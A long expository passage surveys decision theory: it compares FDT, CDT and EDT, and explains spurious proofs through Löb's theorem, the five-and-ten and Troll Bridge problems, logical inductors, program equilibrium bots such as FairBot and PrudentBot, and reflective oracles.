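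Schwarz's case *Procreation* extends the objection to other people's choices. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child, which makes him miserable. A causal reasoner in his place would stay childless and happy. One reader replied that if each generation reasons in exactly the same way, a man whose father had a child cannot choose to remain childless. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice was only probably the same, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better here. FDT does do better if we count the people who would otherwise never have been born, but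 only in the sense that it produces more miserable people.

### A right act or a good agent?

MacAskill suspects that FDT and its rivals are theories of different things. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and needs rules such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a theory of rational choice can give a standard for which acts are right or a good procedure for making decisions. CDT and EDT give standards for acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get rich, they seem to be recommending a procedure, or a kind of agent to build.

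Causal theorists can also evaluate agents. MacAskill proposes a *global* version of CDT, which applies the same test to acts, characters and rules. Defecting may then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the right character to have is a cooperative one if others can detect it. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different things.

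Soares and Levinstein say in a footnote that FDT recommends acts, and considers the algorithm only to reach its recommendation. On that reading, FDT does compete with CDT. Schwarz's review shows why this is confusing. In the blackmail cases, FDT favours refusing because of situations in which no demand arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse. It is odd to describe this as comparing the consequences of two acts.

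Yudkowsky and Soares think the separation between acts and agents can't be right. They say everybody can agree that it would be good news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they find it absurd that parents might have to hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from their children. MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better for her. He also thinks a real person would do best with a collection of rough rules, since nobody could carry out the calculations that any of the three theories requires.

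However, global CDT doesn't recover everything FDT offers. A new disposition, like a causal reasoner's commitment, doesn't help if it is adopted after the predictor has made her prediction.

### What should the experiment vary?

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) defends judging decision theories by their results and compares decision theorists to scientists testing medicines. An experiment changes an independent variable and measures the effect. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary people's acts and hold fixed everything their acts don't cause, including the prediction. Everyone who took the extra $1,000 would then be $1,000 better off. Or we could vary the theory people follow and let the predictor examine them afterwards. Those with a one-boxing theory would then usually get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks the dispute is about what to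 vary, and that someone with a causal outlook can endorse one-boxing, even with transparent boxes.

Greene takes the general approach from Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name "heads" or both name "tails". Game theory gives them no reason to prefer either, and choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads", so they win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is a rational one, however we justify it.

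One objection is that rationality depends on what an agent believes, while experiments measure what happens to her. Greene answers by describing her beliefs in full and imagining the experiment in a world where they are accurate. This makes the test usable, but it doesn't show that theories are what the experiment should vary. A causal theorist can reply that someone standing in front of the boxes can choose only between acts, and can't move herself into the other arm of the experiment.

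Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance can't settle which theory is better. If the prediction may change with the algorithm's output, dominance means something different, and FDT never recommends an act that is dominated in this sense. Because each theory passes its own dominance test, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare how much utility the theories achieve.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but a problem in which a mind reader pays only followers of EDT is not. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

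They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. If somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses while others might win. Schwarz has a more basic complaint. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He sees no neutral reading on which FDT always does best. Demski prefers UDT's standard, which is the highest expected value according to the agent's prior beliefs. That standard is precise for problems with a single player, but a critic who rejects those beliefs as out of date will reject the standard too.

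### One defector among 99 cooperators

Wei Dai proposed a case in which an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) seems to win fairly. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes it as a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas between one CDT agent and 99 agents following logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT and UDT. No agent knows another's code. The 99 reason alike, so if one of them defected, they would all defect against each other. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent defects against all of them.

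If everyone plays everyone else once with the payoffs used above, each of the 99 earns 98 × 2 + 0 = 196 and the CDT agent earns 99 × 3 = 297. The 99 have not made a mistake by their own standard, since they would earn only 99 each if they all defected. But the CDT agent did better in the same tournament without anyone rewarding it for its theory.

A defender of FDT can object that the comparison changes only one of the 100 agents. If all 100 followed FDT, each would earn 198, and if all followed CDT, each would earn 99. That is a good argument for wanting everyone to follow FDT, but in a mixed population FDT agents still earn less than CDT agents. FDT agents continue to cooperate as long as there are at least 51 of them, and with exactly 51, each earns 100 while each CDT agent earns 201. If agents copied whoever was richest, cooperation would disappear.

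*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* generalizes from a similar game, in which two players each name a sum and receive it only if the sums total no more than $10. It argues that for any agent, one can construct a problem in which some rival does better, so no agent is rational in every problem if rationality means winning.

### Making everyone follow the theory

Sjölander scores a theory by the average utility people would have if an intervention made everyone follow it. In Newcomb's problem, with a small prize *s* and a large prize *L*, the score is

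*s* × P(people take two boxes) + *L* × P(the predictor expects one box)

where both probabilities are those that would hold after the intervention. This is the source of the earlier result that CDT does better if the predictor goes only by such things as age and education, and EDT does better if the prediction depends strongly enough on how people decide.

Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everyone, so all theories that recommend one box get the same score, as do all that recommend two. FDT might have an advantage because it can give different advice against the two predictors. An FDT agent would take both boxes if she knew that the predictor went by age and education, and one box if she knew that the prediction depended on her algorithm. If her graph were correct, FDT would match the better of the two older theories in each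 case. Sjölander doesn't draw this conclusion, and it depends on a graph that nobody yet has a method for constructing.

For problems without such predictors, Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. His own *personal decision theory*, in which each person maximises what she expects an act to do for her, scores best of all. Suppose smoking would benefit 60 per cent of people and harm the other 40 per cent by the same amount. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, uses the population average and so recommends smoking to everyone, while personal decision theory recommends it only to those who would benefit. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because "correct beliefs" here means that each person knows exactly what every act would do for her.

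Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition whenever the predictor responds to the theory itself, so the proof doesn't apply there. Sjölander's models also leave out interaction between agents. If we extend his metric to the tournament anyway, FDT scores 198 and CDT scores 99. A policymaker would therefore teach everyone FDT, although a single student who defected would earn 297.

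## What breaks when an agent reasons by proof about its own choice?

FDT needs a graph of the logical connections between the agent's algorithm and everything else, and so far people have had to draw that graph for it. In the early 2010s, several researchers tried to avoid the graph by describing the world as a computer program that contains the agent's own code. The agent chose by proving theorems about what each act would lead to. This made the theory precise enough to check, but the agent's proofs can lead it to take $5 when it could have had $10.

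### Acts that will not happen

If a deterministic agent knows its own code and can work out what the code does, it knows which act it will take. EDT then can't evaluate the other acts, because the probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. For an act the agent is certain not to take, this is 0/0.

Ordinary logic has the opposite problem. It allows too many answers. Mathematicians count "if X, then Y" as false only when X is true and Y is false. So if the agent won't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $10" is true, but so is "if I take the $10, I get nothing".

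Hardware sometimes fails, so no real machine can be certain of its own behaviour. A little doubt makes the probabilities well defined, but not sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes its best act only when a cosmic ray hits its circuits. As an invented example, suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and a ray strong enough to send the agent right also does 50 worth of damage. If the agent goes right, a ray must have hit it, so EDT values going right at 10 − 50 = −40 and recommends the left path. An undamaged agent would get 10 by going right. But as long as an undamaged agent always goes left, going right remains a sign of damage, and −40 remains the correct conditional expectation.

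### Choosing by proof

*Proof-based UDT* replaces probabilities with proofs. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be coded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what they output. Let A() be the policy that the agent's program outputs, and let E() be the outcome that the world's program computes. In plain pseudocode, Soares and Fallenstein's version is:

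```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if PA proves "if A() = p, then E() = o":
            return p
if no proof turns up, return the first policy on the list
```

The search has no time limit, so the algorithm needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a program anyone could run.

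They try it on a case like Retro Blackmail, where the researcher already has the agent's original code. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if she leaves the agent alone, −100 if it pays and −150 if it refuses after she has released the virus. The algorithm tests the outcome 0 first:

| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| If A() = Pay, then E() = 0 | No. The researcher foresees payment and releases the virus, so the agent loses 100. |
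| If A() = Refuse, then E() = 0 | Yes. The code she examines also refuses, so she does nothing. |

The algorithm returns Refuse without testing −100 or −150. It didn't need to be given the fact that the researcher's prediction depends on its code, because a proof that refusing leads to 0 has to establish that dependence. The proof search therefore establishes the connection that FDT needed a graph to represent.

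The method requires that a proof exist, and one may not exist if the world contains chance or if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. Predicting well can also hurt the agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game where two players split up to $10 by each naming a sum, a human names $9, trusting a UDT agent to predict this. The agent does, and names $1.

### Judging a program that always outputs Low

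Proof-based UDT can also be used to evaluate another program's options. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always outputs Low, where the policies High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The algorithm should identify High as the policy that would have been best for this program. But PA can prove that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". The algorithm therefore returns Med if it happens to test Med before High, and returns the right answer only by luck if it tests High first.

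Perhaps it makes no sense to ask what would happen if an agent chose differently. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and how complicated something must be before we can ask this question about it.

But the algorithm is safe when it evaluates itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not choose some policy *p*. PA would then also prove that choosing *p* leads to the best outcome on the list. The algorithm tests the best outcome first, so it would return either *p* or another policy for which PA proves the same thing. It can't return *p*, because PA would then have proved something false. So it returns the other policy and actually gets the best outcome. If PA has no such proof against any policy, every proof the search finds describes a genuine consequence. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known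 Search Order* (2014).

In the blackmail case, PA can't prove that the agent will refuse. If it could, it would also prove that paying leads to 0, and the algorithm, which tests Pay first, would pay. To conclude that the agent refuses, we have to assume that everything PA proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

PA cannot make that assumption about itself. To establish that its proofs can be trusted, it would have to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that PA proves this only when it also proves P, a result called *Löb's theorem*.

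The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. That proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P is provable then P is true, so P is true. We have shown that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. So S is provable, and therefore so is P.

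Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is "0 = 1". "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency.

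Löb's theorem is easy to misuse. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle in which a careless step leads to the conclusion that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1. The theorem requires PA to prove "if P is provable, then P", but the careless step only assumes it.

### Five dollars or ten

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant apply the theorem to an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

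```
Agent A():
    search for a proof of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

World U():
    return whatever A() returns
```

It looks as though the agent must take the $10, since $5 is never better. But let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

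1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. A long enough search will find a proof with *x* > *y*, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true too, because its first part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

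This *spurious proof* contains no error. It shows that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10, which is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

### Could the agent really find that proof?

Many readers object to step 2, and *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out their objection in full. For the argument to work, the agent must prove that it would act on a proof of P if there were one. But it might find a proof favouring the $10 first and stop searching. To rule this out, it would have to know that no such proof exists, which it can't know without trusting its own consistency. We could instead build the agent to look only for a proof of P, but then it would be no surprise that it took the $5, because we would have rigged it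 to do so.

The first half of this objection doesn't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. The order in which it finds proofs doesn't matter, because proofs that favour the $10 don't stop its search and any proof that favours the $5 makes it take the $5. The second half is stronger. The agent takes the $10 by default and looks only for reasons to take the $5, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is slightly cheating. A more even-handed agent would find a payoff for each act and take the act with the larger payoff. If it looked for short proofs first, it would find the non-spurious ones and take the $10.

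Benson-Tilsen studied an even-handed agent that tests possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. Crucially, the agent knows its own search order. His theorem implies that, if ties go to the $10, this agent wrongly takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is below 5 and also below the first payoff it tests for the $5.

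Suppose the agent tests 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, PA would also prove that taking the $10 leads to 0. The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and wouldn't take the $10. So if "the agent doesn't take the $10" is provable, it is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The requirement in the objection is real, but an agent can meet it just by testing payoffs in an unlucky order and knowing that order.

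Looking for short proofs first isn't a reliable defence either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers a world that carries out a long, pointless calculation before it pays the $10. A genuine proof has to work through the whole calculation, but a spurious one can skip it by showing that the agent never takes the $10. The spurious proof may therefore be much shorter. The paper also describes an agent that obeys any valid proof it receives about which act is best, and shows that someone who gives it only valid proofs can still make it take $5 instead of $10.

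### Playing chicken with the universe

The agent can avoid the danger by making it impossible to prove that it won't take some act. Vladimir Nesov proposed the *chicken rule*, under which the agent, before doing anything else, checks whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that it won't take a particular act, and if so, takes that act at once. The agent never has to act on this rule, because doing so would make one of PA's theorems false.

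Vladimir Slepnev used the chicken rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) to prove that an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The world's program fills the opaque box if the agent one-boxes (A() = 1) and leaves it empty if the agent two-boxes (A() = 2), so PA can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing leads to $42. This contradicts the $1,000,000 payoff, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if PA proves only truths, the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box, which gets it $1,000,000.

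Benson-Tilsen shows that testing the highest possible payoff first for every act is the search order that guarantees his agents the best choice, whatever the true payoffs are. He considers this equivalent to playing chicken. It also explains why Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, which tests outcomes from best to worst, was safe when it evaluated itself.

He isn't happy with the result because the agent protects itself by sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent could immediately take any act it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

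A simpler repair is to ask what the world's program would return if it contained a different agent, one that takes the $10. This solves the five-and-ten problem without self-reference. But Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Swapping in a different agent changes only the parts of the world already labelled as the agent, so a predictor that runs an unlabelled copy would still make the same prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would therefore take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

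### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that the chicken rule makes worse, and Demski wrote it up as *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to it, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10 to the agent. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, and the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10.

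Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA must have proved that crossing is worth 10. PA can also check the agent's search, so it proves that the agent crosses and therefore gets 10. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. The agent can go through this argument in PA, so it concludes that crossing would get it blown up, and it wades through the stream instead.

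The agent stays off the bridge because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. That is much stranger than staying off because it can't prove that its logic is sound, which would be somewhat understandable in an agent that acts only on proof.

The excuse disappears if the agent can weigh risks. Suppose it maximises expected utility, gives probability 1 to anything it has proved, and follows the chicken rule by taking any act that has probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is what makes the agent cross. If the agent could prove that it would lose 10 units of utility by crossing, crossing would look worse than wading, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The claim that crossing loses 10 units is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's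 theorem it is provable. The same argument works for a loss of any size, so the agent would wade even to avoid losing a millionth of a unit.

The first agent reasons that if it crosses, its logic must be inconsistent, so it should not cross. One reader thought this sounded quite sane. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what follows from a move before deciding that only a madman would play it. A player who starts by assuming the move is mad may reject a good move merely because they weren't going to make it. Demski also compares inconsistency in this problem to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The agent treats crossing as a symptom of inconsistency, as EDT treats smoking as a symptom of the lesion.

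Troll Bridge also counts against identifying spurious conditionals by checking whether their shortest proofs work by showing that the agent won't take the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses an early version of the problem against a conjecture of this kind by Garrabrant. In that version, a short proof links crossing to the bad payoff, yet crossing doesn't seem to cause the payoff in any ordinary sense.

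### Learning from random acts

Perhaps the agent should try the other acts to find out what they lead to. Under *epsilon-exploration*, it takes each act with some small probability, at moments it can't predict. In the five-and-ten problem, it would occasionally take the $10, see that it got $10, and correct its mistake.

An agent that sometimes explores at random will eventually do something disastrous if it makes enough decisions. It can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, because an unpredictable action may not have the same results as a routine one. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might benefit the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a one-off worth punishing, but an agent that stole deliberately would never get the job. In Troll Bridge,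 the troll can count random exploration as a bad reason for crossing, and then the argument from Löb's theorem works again.

### Betting on what you won't do

Agents that search for proofs can't act on a mathematical claim until they have proved or disproved it. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that gives such claims probabilities in the meantime. It works like a market in which simple programs trade on mathematical statements, and a statement's price serves as its probability. Programs that bet well grow richer and have more influence on later prices.

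*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Garrabrant, shows that an agent relying on such a market can still take the $5 forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. The agent follows the resulting prices and takes the $5. The first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing, so it can place the same bets the next day.

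This is a worst case, so it shows only that some logical inductors fail. A commenter on Garrabrant's post added that an inductor handles the plain five-and-ten problem correctly if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved and respects the basic rules of logic. The difficulty remains in problems where the agent can't prove the payoffs in time and has to generalise from experience.

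Exploration would make the trader lose money on its false bet, but Garrabrant found that exploration fails in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent gets the bill it takes, plus a bonus of, say, $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 earns about $105 a round, and one that almost always takes the $10 earns about $10. But the market has no information about when the agent will explore, so whatever probability it assigns, the agent gets $5 more on the rounds when it takes the $10. The agent therefore learns to two-box, taking the $10 nearly every time and losing almost all of the bonus.

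Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent goes back to its beliefs from before the coin toss. A logical inductor that has just worked out a mathematical fact has no suitable earlier beliefs, because its earlier probabilities don't describe what it would have done had the calculation come out differently. Garrabrant thinks this matters in ordinary life, too. People sometimes refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence won't give them away when they do. An agent that considers only the facts it has already worked out has no reason to do this.

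Demski reports that a logical inductor that explores also fails Troll Bridge. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every round, and then stop crossing once it finds the argument from Löb's theorem.

### Where the problem stands

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book if what it expects to happen *were* it to take an action differs from what it expects *given* that it takes that action. This seems to favour EDT, but EDT fails Troll Bridge. His tentative solution is to keep the two expectations equal without calculating one from the other.

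On Troll Bridge, the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing would both be 10. Suppose it had proved that crossing leads to an explosion. Its conditional expectation would fall, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, so it would still cross, for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. The agent can then no longer prove that if the explosion is provable, it happens, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski acknowledged that he hadn't yet constructed a theory that works this way.

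Some recent work builds uncertainty about the agent's own choices into the model from the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its future moves, as it predicts everything else, instead of planning them. This doesn't settle how the agent should evaluate its current move, since one definition of an act's value makes Self-AIXI evidential and another makes it causal for one step at a time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also has agents predict their own acts, and needs a special rule for acts with probability zero. An agent that considers such an act may infer that it is in a different universe from the one it believed it was in, much as the agent on the left path infers that a cosmic ray must have hit it.

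Löb's theorem has been more successful at explaining how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this as a proof of concept for AI agents that deal with one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) checks this kind of reasoning in the proof checker Lean, settles several open problems and refutes a published example. These results establish what particular programs will do when they meet, but not what would have happened if one of them had acted differently, and there is still no generally accepted way to work that out.

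Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to get stuck taking the smaller bill. People know they will take the $10, and if you ask them what would happen if they took the $5, they may say something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in the problem because nobody can yet write down what people are doing right, even for a choice this simple.

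## What can replace Nash equilibrium when players predict one another?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies you and bases her move on a prediction of yours, but you can't do the same to her. When two players can predict each other, each player's best move depends on a prediction of the other's move, which in turn depends on a prediction of the first player's move.

Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors and each can read the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the simulations nest forever and neither program makes a move. A better method of prediction wouldn't help, because there is no definite pair of moves that both programs could foresee and still want to make. If the first program were going to play rock, the second would foresee this and play paper, but then the first would foresee the paper and play scissors.

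Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe the same problem in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. They point out that even a halting oracle would not solve the problem, because it can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict programs that use the oracle.

Nash equilibrium avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. If both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, each can know the other's strategy without being able to exploit it. But in a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy on the assumption that the other player's strategy stays fixed, and a player who can read your code may respond to the change.

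### Programs that cooperate with their copies

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program for playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent whose code it can read. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's code):
    if the opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
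    otherwise: defect
```

Moshe Tennenholtz returned to the idea in 2004 and defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. With the earlier payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, you get 2 by submitting it too. Any other program makes CliqueBot defect, so you get at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, and they cooperate even though the game is played only once.

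Game theory can explain this without a new principle, since two CliqueBots are a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the moves are programs. A causal reasoner who expected her opponent to submit CliqueBot would submit it too, because her choice of program causes the other program to cooperate. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the larger game. If her opponent submits a program that always defects, she can't get more than 1, and she gets 1 by submitting the same program.

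CliqueBot is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if one had an irrelevant comment added to its code, or if one were written in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would then have to work out in advance which ones are safe.

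### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the test for identical code with a search for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA):

```
FairBot(opponent's code):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with me: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If PA proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Less obviously, two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version of this case, and without hints, all of them got it wrong at first.

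The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, using Löb's theorem. Let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the other does.

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. So if B is provable, A is true, and if A is provable, B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
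4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The same theorem led an agent to take the smaller bill in the five-and-ten problem, but it helps here because the programs look for a proof of the outcome we want. By the same reasoning, two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect would both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

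The proof works even if the two programs have different code. They can be written in different programming languages and, to some extent, use different formal systems.

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

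PrudentBot has to search for the proof about defection in a stronger system than PA. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because PA contains no proof that such a program cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom for this part of its search.

PrudentBot isn't better than FairBot against every opponent. Against a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot would get 2 and PrudentBot only 1. Barasz and colleagues looked for a reasonable sense in which some program of this kind is the best, and found several obstacles.

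These programs have no limit on how long they can search, so nobody could run them as written. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that FairBots still cooperate when their search is limited to a high enough number of characters. More generally, two programs will cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, with longer proofs allowed for longer programs.

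In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an alternative that uses simulation instead of proof. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability, such as 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of the simulated programs cooperates immediately, which takes 100 runs on average. The programs further up the chain then copy that move, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets 3 if Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02. It could have had 2 by cooperating.

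Intuition about programs like these is unreliable, so the Lean proofs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* are especially useful.

### The grain of truth problem

Players who can't read each other's code have to learn from each other's moves. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such learning can lead to Nash equilibrium. Their players play the same game repeatedly, see every move, and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are using (a "grain of truth"), they eventually play almost as they would in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount *ε* by changing strategy.

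The condition is hard to satisfy when the other players are also playing best responses to their beliefs, because the players then need a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player thinks the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever, but doesn't know which round. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is one of the strategies each player thinks the other might be using, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

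The example stops working if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If a patient player defects and her opponent then defects in return, she might suspect that she is playing against tit-for-tat. She could then benefit from cooperating for a round to restore cooperation. But every strategy in the enlarged class defects after both players have defected, so none of them does this. We could add her new strategy too, but that would change the players' beliefs, and therefore which strategies are best responses. We also cannot include every possible strategy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

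John Nachbar showed that the difficulty is general. For many repeated games, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two moves.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomising strategy gives at least some fixed probability.
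- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. In Matching Pennies, a player who maximises expected utility has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails give her exactly the same expected utility. With tiny random changes to the payoffs, exact ties almost never happen, so neither player randomises. A player who learned to predict the other could then win every round, but the loser would have foreseen this if she were equally good at predicting.

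### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues deal with the regress by giving all the players access to the same *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

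The oracle avoids paradox by randomising. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers every such question consistently.

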